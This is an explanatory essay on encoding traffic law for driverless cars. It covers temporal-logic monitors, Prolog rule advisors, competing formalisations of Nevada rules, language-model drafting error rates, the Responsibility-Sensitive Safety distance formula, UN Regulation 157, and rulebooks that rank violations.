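A checker can now produce a result after eight seconds, and the car that the monitor wrongly reported passes if it finishes braking in time. The eight-second limit doesn't come from any traffic law. An engineer would choose such a number, and the one here is only an illustration. For red lights, the engineer could avoid choosing a number by forbidding the car to cross the line while the light is red. Other duties, such as returning to the inside lane after overtaking, are harder to check without a deadline.

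Researchers have tested rules of this kind on recordings of real traffic. Albert Rizaldi and colleagues put German rules on overtaking into linear temporal logic, the version without time limits. According to Karimi and Duggirala's *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, the group first wrote a rule's structure in abstract terms and then gave each term a definition that a computer could calculate. The calculations ran on code generated with Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs. This method separates the legal structure from the measurements, so engineers can revise the definition of a safe distance without rewriting the overtaking rule.

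Yu, Zhao and colleagues report in *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) that Rizaldi's team checked overtaking and safe distance in a traffic dataset. The method needed recorded data, so it could assess a manoeuvre only afterwards. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues later expressed German motorway rules in metric temporal logic, including following distance and restrictions on overtaking. They extracted the rules, made them concrete, defined the basic terms and then composed the formulas. They also argued that court decisions should help make the legal wording concrete, because judges have already had to interpret some of the vague terms.

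Yu and colleagues wanted a monitor that works during the drive. They started from the 49 articles in the road-traffic chapter of a Chinese regulation and found that only 25 concern how motor vehicles drive. Twelve of these regulate actions such as overtaking and turning round, eleven restrict speed, four cover right of way and three cover the distance between vehicles, with some articles in more than one group. A few terms had no usable definition. For example, the regulation forbids drivers to "hinder" others in certain situations but doesn't define hindering.

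A monitor in a moving car also has less information than somebody studying a recording. When a car moves into the lane on its right, it may be changing lanes or starting an illegal overtake on that side, and its past movements don't show which. Yu and colleagues therefore gave their monitor the car's planned manoeuvre as well as its sensor data. They tested it on recordings of Chinese motorways and junctions, and used the driving in those recordings to discuss where to set thresholds. This is a sensible way to find limits that most drivers already respect, but it also means common practice helps define what counts as legal.

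### Encoding the whole Highway Code

Most of these projects cover one type of manoeuvre or road. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and produced 313 Prolog rules. They left out rules that don't concern driverless cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts, so the totals are close only by coincidence.

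Their program, the Rules of the Road Advisor, runs inside the car and gives advice without taking any decisions. The car sends it three things: a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency"; a set of beliefs, such as that the light is red; and a set of intentions, such as approaching the traffic light. Each rule has its own context, beliefs and intentions. For a rule r and a situation s, the rule applies when

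`context(r) = context(s)`, `beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s)` and `intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s)`,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The Advisor collects the actions from every rule that applies and returns them with the label "must" or "should".

If a car has left its fog lights on after driving out of fog, the coded rules return the instruction to turn them off. They also return instructions to drive with care and attention, show consideration for others and not drive dangerously. Turning off the lights is easy, but Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that it would be very difficult to define consideration for a car, and they leave that problem to others.

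Even the fog-light rule changed slightly when it was translated into Prolog. Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, generally to less than 100 metres, and adds that drivers "may also use" fog lights. The Prolog version replaces the 100-metre figure with a belief called `visibilitySeriouslyReduced`, which the car has to work out for itself, and turns the permission to use fog lights into a recommendation. A car that follows all of the Advisor's recommendations will switch on its fog lights whenever visibility is seriously reduced, whereas the Highway Code leaves the choice to the driver.

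The researchers tested the Advisor on simple simulated cars in three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle ahead and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car obeyed every recommendation. Another, which they named "morally bankrupt", obeyed only those labelled "must". Both obeyed the traffic light. The morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle, and it made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic. Collenette and colleagues would fail it in a driving test, even though they consider its driving strictly legal.

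That verdict of legality is open to doubt, because showing consideration for others is one of the Advisor's "must" actions. The car probably did break a legal duty, but the program lacked the definition needed to detect the breach. The experiment is tiny, but it counts against encoding only the legally binding rules on the grounds that they are precise. Some binding duties are vague, and the optional advice contains much of the detail about how to meet them.

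McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, predicted that legal reasoning inside a moving car would take too much computing for split-second decisions. The Advisor answered a query about a red light in about a thousandth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer, so speed doesn't look like a serious obstacle for rules this simple. Their other concern still stands, which is that someone has to decide who takes over duties the law gives to the driver, such as making sure that children wear seat belts. The car could be programmed not to move, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger. The Advisor's red-light query includes the belief that all passengers are wearing seat belts as required, which assumes that the car can detect whether they are.

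The Advisor matches rules to situations in a way that lets new information add advice but never withdraw it, unless the context changes. Defeasible logic lets one rule override another, so new information can also withdraw a conclusion. Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues used a version that also expresses obligations and permissions to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. They linked the encoded rules to a structured description of the road and the vehicles on it, then ran simulated scenarios to test whether the system could correctly determine when overtaking was safe. Collenette and colleagues report that the team had domain experts interpret the simulations to make sure the results were truthful. This is a better test than checking that the code runs, because it compares the system's answers with human judgement. It still depends on which scenarios the team chose and how far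 experts agree about them.

### Two readings of Nevada law

Different teams may formalise even a short rule differently. Motional, which was running an automated service in Nevada, and Kontrol, a company that checks vehicles against traffic law, independently formalised the same two Nevada rules. The researchers chose them for contrast, since yielding at an intersection clearly requires judgement, while the turn-signal rule specifies distances in feet.

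The teams agreed on a template beforehand. Each formal rule would include its purpose and legal source, the conditions under which it applies, and a test for whether a car has broken it. It could also include a measure of how serious the violation is. For a speed limit, the test might be whether the car's speed v(t) exceeds the limit at any time t, and the measure might grow with the excess speed.

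The two teams used similar mathematics for space and time but arrived at different rules. Motional tried to satisfy both the wording of each law and the intention behind it, which produced broader and stricter rules. Kontrol kept as close to the text as it could and assumed that other laws covered anything the text left out, so its rules were narrower. The rules also differed because Kontrol planned to check cars while they were driving and needed rules that a computer could evaluate quickly from the information available at that moment.

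The supposedly easy rule produced the clearest disagreement. Nevada requires a driver to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and 300 feet elsewhere. Neither the law nor Kontrol's version sets a maximum, but Motional added one from other sources. A car that drove for half a mile with its indicator flashing could therefore pass Kontrol's test and fail Motional's.

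The researchers also found several other places where careful people could reach different results:

- The law covers turning "from a direct course", which read literally could include swerving or following a bend in the road.
- Somebody has to decide where a turn begins before anyone can measure 100 feet back from it.
- The car has to know whether it is in a business or residential district, so the map or the perception system needs that information.
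- A car that joins a road 80 feet before its next turning can't signal for 100 feet, and the law doesn't provide for this.

The signalling distance also creates a timing problem. At 30 mph a car covers 100 feet in about 2.3 seconds, so it must decide on the turn at least that long beforehand. If it changes its plan later, for example to go round an obstruction, the violation may become apparent only afterwards. Another Nevada rule, on centre turn lanes, can also conflict with the signalling distance.

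Yielding is hard to code partly because the word has several meanings. Karimi and Duggirala found that California's driver handbook uses "yield" for slowing down or stopping at a sign, moving to the right to let a faster vehicle pass, and reversing up a steep road to make room for an oncoming car. They concluded that programmers should choose a context first and then formalise its rules, because no single definition of yielding would fit every context.

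To turn Nevada's intersection rule into code, a programmer has to decide which car must yield when two arrive at almost the same moment or at very different speeds. The programmer also has to decide how much space the yielding car must leave. On a strict reading, it may not enter the intersection until the other car has left, while on a lenient reading it only has to keep out of the area where the two paths overlap. A car that edges forward and waits in the middle breaks the strict rule but obeys the lenient one. Checking either rule during the drive may also require predicting the other car's path. Companies use their own prediction methods, so their checkers could still disagree even with the same definition.

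The differences between the two teams' versions show that a company can't settle what its cars should do just by promising to follow the law as written. Two teams and two rules are too few to show how often such differences arise across a whole traffic code, though the researchers suspected that more teams would have produced more versions. The result also gives some support to writing rules down. In a system that learns to drive from data, the tendencies about when to yield and how early to signal amount to an interpretation of the law that nobody can read. With two written versions, a regulator can see that one has a maximum signalling distance and ask which is right.

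### Letting language models write the first draft

Encoding hundreds of rules by hand is slow, and every country has its own, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. The models could also consult the law during the drive, but if they encode the rules before release, people have time to check the results. In an early attempt from 2024, TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic. It was right 72.91% of the time, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

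Dal Pont and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, draft Highway Code rules in Logical English. The model split each rule into sentences, picked out who must do what under which conditions, matched the pieces to templates and assembled them. A syntax checker sent any errors back to the model for correction. Three reviewers with experience of logic programming then judged the output for four junction rules by majority.

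The reviewers judged the step-by-step reasoning sound for all four rules and found no invented content. They considered three of the four translations faithful to the source, but only one correct in the end. One translation left out relevant information. Two contained syntax errors, and the model identified one of these but repaired neither. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its error-correction phase improves accuracy, though four rules are far too few to measure an error rate.

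Another worked example in the paper contains a different mistake. Rule 175 requires drivers to stop at the line unless the light is green. If the light turns amber, they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. The model produced one rule that `ego` must stop if the light is not green, and another that `ego` can go on at amber in those two cases. Because amber is not green, both rules apply to a car that is too close to stop safely, and they contradict each other. A human reader understands the second rule as an exception to the first, but the model's draft doesn't record that.

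The largest error figures come from Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, who tested GPT-4.1 on twenty rules about the solid white line. They took the rules from German court decisions, kept the legal phrasing and translated them into English. The model had to produce Prolog by one of three methods:

| Method | Rules correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
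| From ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| From a loose form of Logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| In four guided stages, with no worked examples | 15 of 20 | 25% |

The guided method makes the model describe the traffic scene before it writes any code. One rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The model first lists the driver, the action, the conditions and any unstated background, such as the fact that the line separates opposing traffic. It then describes the scene in a few sentences, turns it into Prolog and explains the result. The finished code correctly forbids only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane. A less careful translation might have banned all overtaking on the road.

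Rewriting the rules in a form of Logical English first didn't help, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes a restricted language will make translation easier. But the results differed from those for ordinary English by only one rule, and the inputs didn't follow Logical English's strict grammar. Even the guided method led by only three rules. If its 25% error rate held for the Advisor's 313 rules, about 78 would be wrong. The true figure could be lower, because the white-line rules rely heavily on unstated background and many Highway Code rules are plainer.

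GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are old models by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but some problems don't depend much on the quality of the model. The German benchmark came with a list of 60 terms, but GPT-4.1 was free to invent others. If a draft uses `travelling_on` while the rest of the rule base uses `driving_on`, the new rule will never apply, because perception never supplies a fact under that name. Zin and colleagues leave such mismatches to a later review process that would combine automatic comparison with human checking. A better model also can't look up the legal meaning of a safe gap if the law has never defined one.

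Dal Pont and colleagues propose that each draft should pass a syntax check, then small test scenarios with known answers, then a traffic simulation, and then a review by legal and transport experts. Their evaluation concentrates on drafting and syntax. The coded Rule 170 would pass a syntax check even with its turning condition missing. A test scenario would expose the omission only if someone thought to include a car going straight on past a pedestrian waiting at a side street.

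## Putting numbers on a safe distance

Somebody still has to decide how big a safe gap is for the coded versions of Rule 171. A simpler version of this problem arises when one car follows another in a lane. German law requires the driver behind to keep "a sufficient distance" to stop safely even if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found that researchers had coded this rule in several ways. It was also unclear how to estimate the maximum possible braking, which can vary with the road surface.

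The best-known formula for this distance comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and is part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presented RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has five rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give you right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

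Mobileye's researchers wanted a formula partly because road testing reveals little about rare crashes. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start over after every change to the planning software. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in early 2026, that distance would take about 144 years.

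### Deriving the formula

The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it speeds up during that moment. It then brakes, but less hard than the front car. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| `d` | Minimum gap between the rear car's front end and the front car's back end | To be calculated |
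| `v_r` | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (about 45 mph) |
| `v_f` | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| `ρ` | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| `a` | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| `b_min` | Weakest braking the rear car will apply after that | 4 m/s² |
| `b_max` | Hardest braking the front car will apply | 8 m/s² |

A car braking at a steady rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rest is a matter of adding up distances:

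1. During the response time, the rear car travels `v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ²`, which is 10.4 m. Its speed rises to `v_r + ρ·a`, or 21.5 m/s.
2. It then brakes to a halt over `(v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min)`, which is 57.8 m.
3. Meanwhile, the front car stops after `v_f²/(2·b_max)`, which is 25 m.
4. The gap has to make up the difference between the rear car's total and the front car's.

This gives:

`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)`

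or zero if the result is negative. In the example, d is 68.2 − 25, or about 43.2 m.

Much of that distance depends on the value assumed for `b_min`. Raising it from 4 to 6 cuts the rear car's braking distance to 38.5 m and the gap to about 23.9 m. The speeds and the law are the same as before, but the engineer now promises that the car will always brake 50% harder in an emergency. The choice also affects how many cars a lane can carry. If every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane moving at 20 m/s could carry about 1,500 cars an hour with `b_min` at 4 and 2,500 with it at 6.

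RSS has a separate formula for cars that meet head-on in the same lane. It adds their stopping distances together, because neither car is moving out of the other's way. Two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of about 156 m if the one on the correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². RSS also defines a minimum sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Otherwise, every car in the next lane would count as a danger.

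### What the proof guarantees

RSS also defines a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than `a`. After that, it must brake at `b_min` or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it has to wait for a safe gap before setting off.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car following these instructions never hits the car in front. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it has only just fallen below d, and d is long enough for the emergency described above. The dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, once the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a separate proof of the lengthwise rule in KeYmaera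 X, a program that checks proofs about computer-controlled moving machines.

The guarantee assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than `b_max`, that the rear car achieves `b_min`, and that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If all road users stayed within these assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

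On real roads, the promise is only that the car won't cause a collision. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the Mobileye researchers concede that only staying parked would rule this out. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, gives the example of a comet, which the proof can leave out because nobody would hold the car responsible for hitting one. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but passengers also want to avoid crashes that are someone else's fault. Only the fifth rule, about avoiding accidents where possible, addresses that directly.

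### Bad brakes, ice and hills

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives the most detailed criticism of the formula, finding that it can miss a crash that happens while both cars are still braking. Intel funded the project, and Jack Weast worked at Intel.

Suppose the rear car in the example can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car, perhaps an overloaded van, at only 4 m/s². The rear car would stop in 39 m and the van in 50 m, so the formula gives a negative number and sets the gap at zero. But the rear car starts braking later than the van, so for a moment it is moving faster, and it needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid touching the van. The original proof didn't cover this case because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and his co-authors added a second calculation for it and use the larger of the two distances.

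Their other objection is harder to fix, because a car can't know most of the braking values. It can't inspect the brakes or tyres of the vehicle ahead, and its own brakes may be wet or overheated. The two cars' tyres may also follow slightly different tracks, so one brakes on cleared road and the other on ice. On a downhill road that drops one metre in every ten, gravity also takes about 1 m/s² off both cars' braking, which would lengthen the example gap from 43 m to about 59 m.

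Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s under various braking conditions. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one that could hardly slow down, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. If a company made its cars always keep the worst-case gap, people would not want to ride in them or drive behind them.

They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "steep road with possible ice", each with its own braking limits and its own proof. The car would estimate which part it was in, and could switch to a cautious one before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hadn't detected any ice. They admit that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but reply that it separates what engineers can prove from what the car has to estimate.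 This is an advantage because a company can test the two separately. But if the car mistakes an icy road for a dry one, it will use the braking limits for a dry road, and the proof behind them won't apply.

Esterle and colleagues also note that RSS can check a car against only one other vehicle at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors chose this deliberately. The car works out its proper response to each vehicle separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This is quick to compute, and the limits can't contradict each other. If RSS also required cars to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front. The drawback is that RSS doesn't require a car to do anything about a tailgater.

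### Where the values come from

Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set the values, because each one is an assumption about what drivers may expect of each other. A high `b_max` covers more of the cars on the road but produces very timid driving. If `b_max` were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the example gap would be 68 m.

In the meantime, developers have had to choose these values themselves. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its free RSS software, suggests a response time of 1 second for the driverless car and 2 seconds for everybody else. It takes its braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, though it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². With a `b_max` of 12, the example gap would grow from 43 m to about 51 m.

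Intel chose its sideways values so that two cars in neighbouring lanes can pass each other without triggering a response. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre on each side, so neither car may drift further than that before correcting itself. Intel therefore assumes that cars accelerate sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s², although it notes that much higher values are physically possible. The proof doesn't cover a driver who swerves, because swerving breaks this assumption.

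Other researchers have chosen values for the formula to match a rule of thumb. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 m at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a `b_min` of 6 so that the RSS distance roughly matches this rule. With the paper's values, the formula gives about 48 m at 100 km/h.

Drivers don't always follow custom, though. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022) compared recorded American driving with the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front, and found that drivers departed from the rule by around 10% on average. In Dutch motorway data from drones and a driving simulator, people kept to a similar safety threshold for a median of 38% to 90% of the time. That threshold came from a different formula, but compliance again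 depended greatly on the value used for how hard the cars could brake, which could change whether most drivers appeared careful or reckless.

A car that keeps a much longer gap than the drivers around it will hold up traffic and may lead others to cut in. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (2025) tests RSS on recorded motorway driving in Shanghai, calls it overly conservative, and presents a modified version designed to shorten the gap without making it less safe. Defenders reply that the values are adjustable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". That answers the complaint about timid driving, but it also means that we learn little about a car from the label "RSS-compliant"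 unless its maker publishes the values.

Engineers can also estimate the values from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, infers their acceleration and braking limits from their recorded paths instead of using fixed numbers. This should produce more natural driving. However, `b_max` depends on how hard people could brake, and most recordings contain so few emergency stops that they only show how hard people usually brake.

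### IEEE 2846 and UN Regulation 157

IEEE 2846, a technical standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, covers the assumptions behind formulas like this one. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account. It doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and it doesn't guarantee that a car is safe overall. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values or ranges for the assumptions, so companies still do much of the work of choosing the numbers.

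The standard is still active. An amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user, and IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale, with formal publication due in the summer. Eight companies had votes in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Weast chaired the group until 2022, according to IEEE (2022), but neither Intel nor Mobileye was a voting member by 2026. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. The companies that have to make the assumptions therefore help decide which assumptions are reasonable.

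*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets binding minimum distances. It applies to systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h and hand control back to a human driver when necessary. It therefore doesn't cover robotaxis, but it shows how a regulator can write a safe distance into law. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap is the car's speed multiplied by a time that rises from 1 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. For lorries and buses, the time is up to 2.4 seconds.

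At 50 km/h, the various methods give very different distances:

| Method | Gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| RSS with Intel's suggested values | 41.4 m |
| German rule of thumb | 25.0 m |
| RSS with the example values above | 24.9 m |
| RSS fitted to the German rule of thumb | 20.9 m |
| UN Regulation 157, for cars | 20.8 m |
| RSS with the example values, but `b_min` = 6 | 15.0 m |

The UN rule is easier to check than RSS, because an inspector needs only the car's speed and the gap. It leaves out braking ability, but a separate clause requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that brakes with full force, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 26.7 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car would have to brake at about 4.7 m/s² or more under the RSS formula, using the response time and acceleration from the example. A car can easily brake that hard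 on a dry road but can't on ice, where it would have to leave a larger gap.

The two approaches also differ when the gap becomes slightly too short. The original version of RSS requires the car to brake firmly after the response time. The UN rule requires it to restore the gap at the next opportunity without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency, which disrupts the traffic behind less. Mobileye's later paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), made RSS more flexible by allowing other patterns of braking, each with its own safe distance.

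Above 60 km/h, Regulation 157 gives no figures and requires the car to keep the minimum distance set by the country it is in. In Germany, that is "a sufficient distance", so the maker again has to supply the number. The UN has continued to amend the regulation, but the changes it adopted in June 2025 mostly concerned lane changes and terminology, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

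The regulation's test for changing lanes is closer to the question in Rule 171, because it concerns moving into the path of an approaching vehicle. The car may not make that vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between them must never fall below the distance the car covers in one second. The test allows the other driver 0.4 seconds to react if the car has already been moving sideways for at least a second with the approaching vehicle in full view, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. A car doing 100 km/h could therefore pull out in front of one doing 130 km/h if it was at least 43 m ahead with the shorter reaction time, or 51 m with the longer one. A similar test could work for a car waiting at a stop sign, but someone would have to decide how hard a driver on the main road should have to brake to let it in.

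## Exceptions, conflicting rules and justified rule-breaking

Two traffic rules can conflict even when engineers have coded both correctly and chosen sensible numbers. Nevada's signalling rule, which Motional and Kontrol coded differently, requires a car to signal continuously for at least 300 feet before a turn outside business and residential districts. Another Nevada rule forbids a car to travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. If the signal for the left turn can begin only once the car is in that lane, no car can obey both rules. If one unbroken signal counts for both entering the lane and turning, the car can start signalling earlier and obey both. Most people would leave the indicator on, but a programmer has to choose one of these readings.

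In 2015, police stopped a Google car for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The car was allowed on that road because cars of its class could lawfully use roads with limits of up to 35 mph, according to the police statement in Inverse's *Google's Driverless Car Is Pulled Over for Driving Too Slowly*. The rule against impeding traffic, section 22400(a) of the California Vehicle Code, makes an exception if the low speed is necessary for safety, because of a hill, or to comply with the law. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015) that the officer didn't issue a ticket.

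The conflict here was between the law and Google's own cap of 25 mph, not between two laws. A speed limit prohibits driving faster than a certain speed, but arguably doesn't permit driving at any speed below it, as Prakken points out in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). The law accepts safety as one reason for driving slowly, but the cap applied whatever the traffic, so it is hard to call it necessary when a queue was building up behind the car.

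### Turning priorities into exceptions

Legislators settle many conflicts between rules in advance. Under Dutch law, an officer's instructions outrank signs and rules, signs outrank general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies. Two general principles cover many other cases: a specific rule outranks a general one, and a statute outranks a regulation. Courts settle some of the rest. A programmer who worked only from the legislation would miss the Dutch Supreme Court's 2002 decision that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out, must give way to everyone, whatever the ordinary priority rules require.

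Prakken shows how to get these priorities into a form that engineers can use. He starts with three rules and keeps them close to the legal text:

- **Keep right:** on a public road, a driver must keep to the right-hand lane.
- **Traffic jam:** in a motorway traffic jam, a driver has no duty to keep to the right-hand lane.
- **Officer:** if an authorised officer orders something, a driver must do it.

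The officer rule outranks the other two because a specific article gives it priority. The traffic-jam rule outranks the keep-right rule because it is more specific. Software then converts these priorities into explicit exceptions. The keep-right rule becomes:

`on_public_road and not exception_to_keep_right → must keep right`

`exception_to_keep_right if and only if motorway_jam or officer_orders_car_out_of_right_lane or …`

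The dots stand for any other exceptions in the law. After the conversion, an engineer can read one rule and find all its exceptions. For example, a company that wants its cars to choose the fastest lane in a traffic jam can link that policy to the converted traffic-jam rule and check the rule's exceptions. The same method would repair the language model's draft of Rule 175, which required a car to stop at an amber light and also allowed it to go on. The permission to go on would become an exception to the duty to stop.

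One exception in Prakken's illustration seems wrong. It switches off the traffic-jam rule when an officer orders the car out of the right-hand lane. That order doesn't conflict with the traffic-jam rule, which already allows the car to leave the lane. The conflict arises when the officer orders the car into the right-hand lane. With the exceptions as printed, the rules would then imply both that the car must keep right, because of the officer, and that it has no duty to keep right, because of the jam. This mistake is easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to follow Prakken's advice and let software do the conversion.

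Software can only convert priorities and exceptions that somebody has written down. Dutch law has a general ban on endangering or impeding other traffic. This ban overrides any specific rule that would lead to danger, but nobody can list every situation in which, for example, keeping right would be dangerous.

### Scoring violations in a rulebook

An exception also either applies or doesn't. When a car can't avoid breaking some rule, a list of exceptions doesn't help it break the least important one, or break it as little as possible. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that does. They developed it for the cars of nuTonomy, which later became part of Motional.

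In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a violation score to every possible outcome. Zero means the car complied fully, and higher scores mean worse violations. In a simple example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays 1 m across the lane divider gets a violation score of 1 m for the rule "stay in lane".

The way a violation is scored affects how a car breaks a rule when it has to. With a yes-or-no score for a 45 km/h limit, driving at 46 km/h for a second is as bad as driving at 90 km/h for a minute. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. With the second measure, an overtake that takes 5 seconds at up to 50 km/h scores 25, and one that takes 2 seconds at up to 60 km/h scores 30. Lower scores are better, so the car would choose the slower overtake, but it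 would choose the faster one if only time counted.

A rulebook also ranks the rules by importance, but it may leave some pairs unranked, which mathematicians call a partial order. Path x is at least as good as path y if it meets this condition:

`for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)`

Path x may do worse than path y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If neither path meets this condition relative to the other, the rulebook doesn't rank them.

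Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* explains its method with a common example, a vehicle double-parked next to a solid line. Suppose a van blocks part of the car's lane and leaves 2.3 m between itself and the line. The car is 2 m wide and is supposed to pass at least 1 m from the van. The oncoming lane is empty, so none of the three possible paths breaks the top-ranked rule, which forbids collisions.

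| Path | Distance over the line | Clearance missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | Until the van leaves |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 |

If the rule against delay outranks the rules on lane-keeping and clearance, and neither of those outranks the other, waiting is the worst choice. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should cross the line or stay in its lane and pass with less clearance. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a regulator can leave details to the manufacturer. They tested both rankings with a research car's planner. With clearance ranked first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle more room. The path stayed in the lane and passed closer when lane-keeping ranked first.

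A car has to choose one path, so its maker needs a complete ranking of the rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the most important rule each of two paths breaks and prefers the path whose broken rule ranks lower. If both paths break the same rule, or rules of equal rank, it prefers the path with the lower violation score. If those scores are equal, it compares the paths on the next most important rules.

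Under this procedure, no amount of breaking a lower-ranked rule can outweigh even the slightest violation of a higher-ranked one. Suppose the clearance rule ranks above both the solid-line rule and the delay rule, so the car can't squeeze past the van. If the solid-line rule outranks the delay rule, the car waits for as long as the van is there. If the delay rule outranks the solid-line rule, the car crosses the line even when it should wait, such as when a taxi ahead pauses for three seconds to let somebody out.

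### Tolerances and who sets them

A tolerance avoids both results. The maker keeps delay above the line but counts only the part of the delay that exceeds, say, one minute:

`delay violation = max(0, expected delay − 60 seconds)`

All the paths past the taxi now have a delay score of zero, so the choice depends on the rule against crossing the solid line, and the car waits. If the car expects the van to stay for ten minutes, waiting has a delay score of 540 seconds and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues use the same kind of formula for clearance, where a car gets a violation score only if it comes closer to an obstacle than a set distance.

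The car also has to estimate how long the van will stay. It could look for clues, such as a driver unloading boxes, or count the time it has already waited. Either way, the tolerance makes the car's behaviour change at a more sensible point, but the change is still sudden. If the expected delay rises from 59 to 61 seconds, the car goes from having no justification for crossing at all to being justified in crossing as far as necessary.

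Makers can get a smoother trade-off by giving two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores. If a metre over the line counts as much as 60 seconds of delay, crossing by 0.7 m counts as much as 42 seconds, and the car crosses only if the predicted wait is longer than that. Crossing further requires a longer predicted wait. But a maker shouldn't combine collisions with delay like this, because a long enough delay could then justify hitting somebody.

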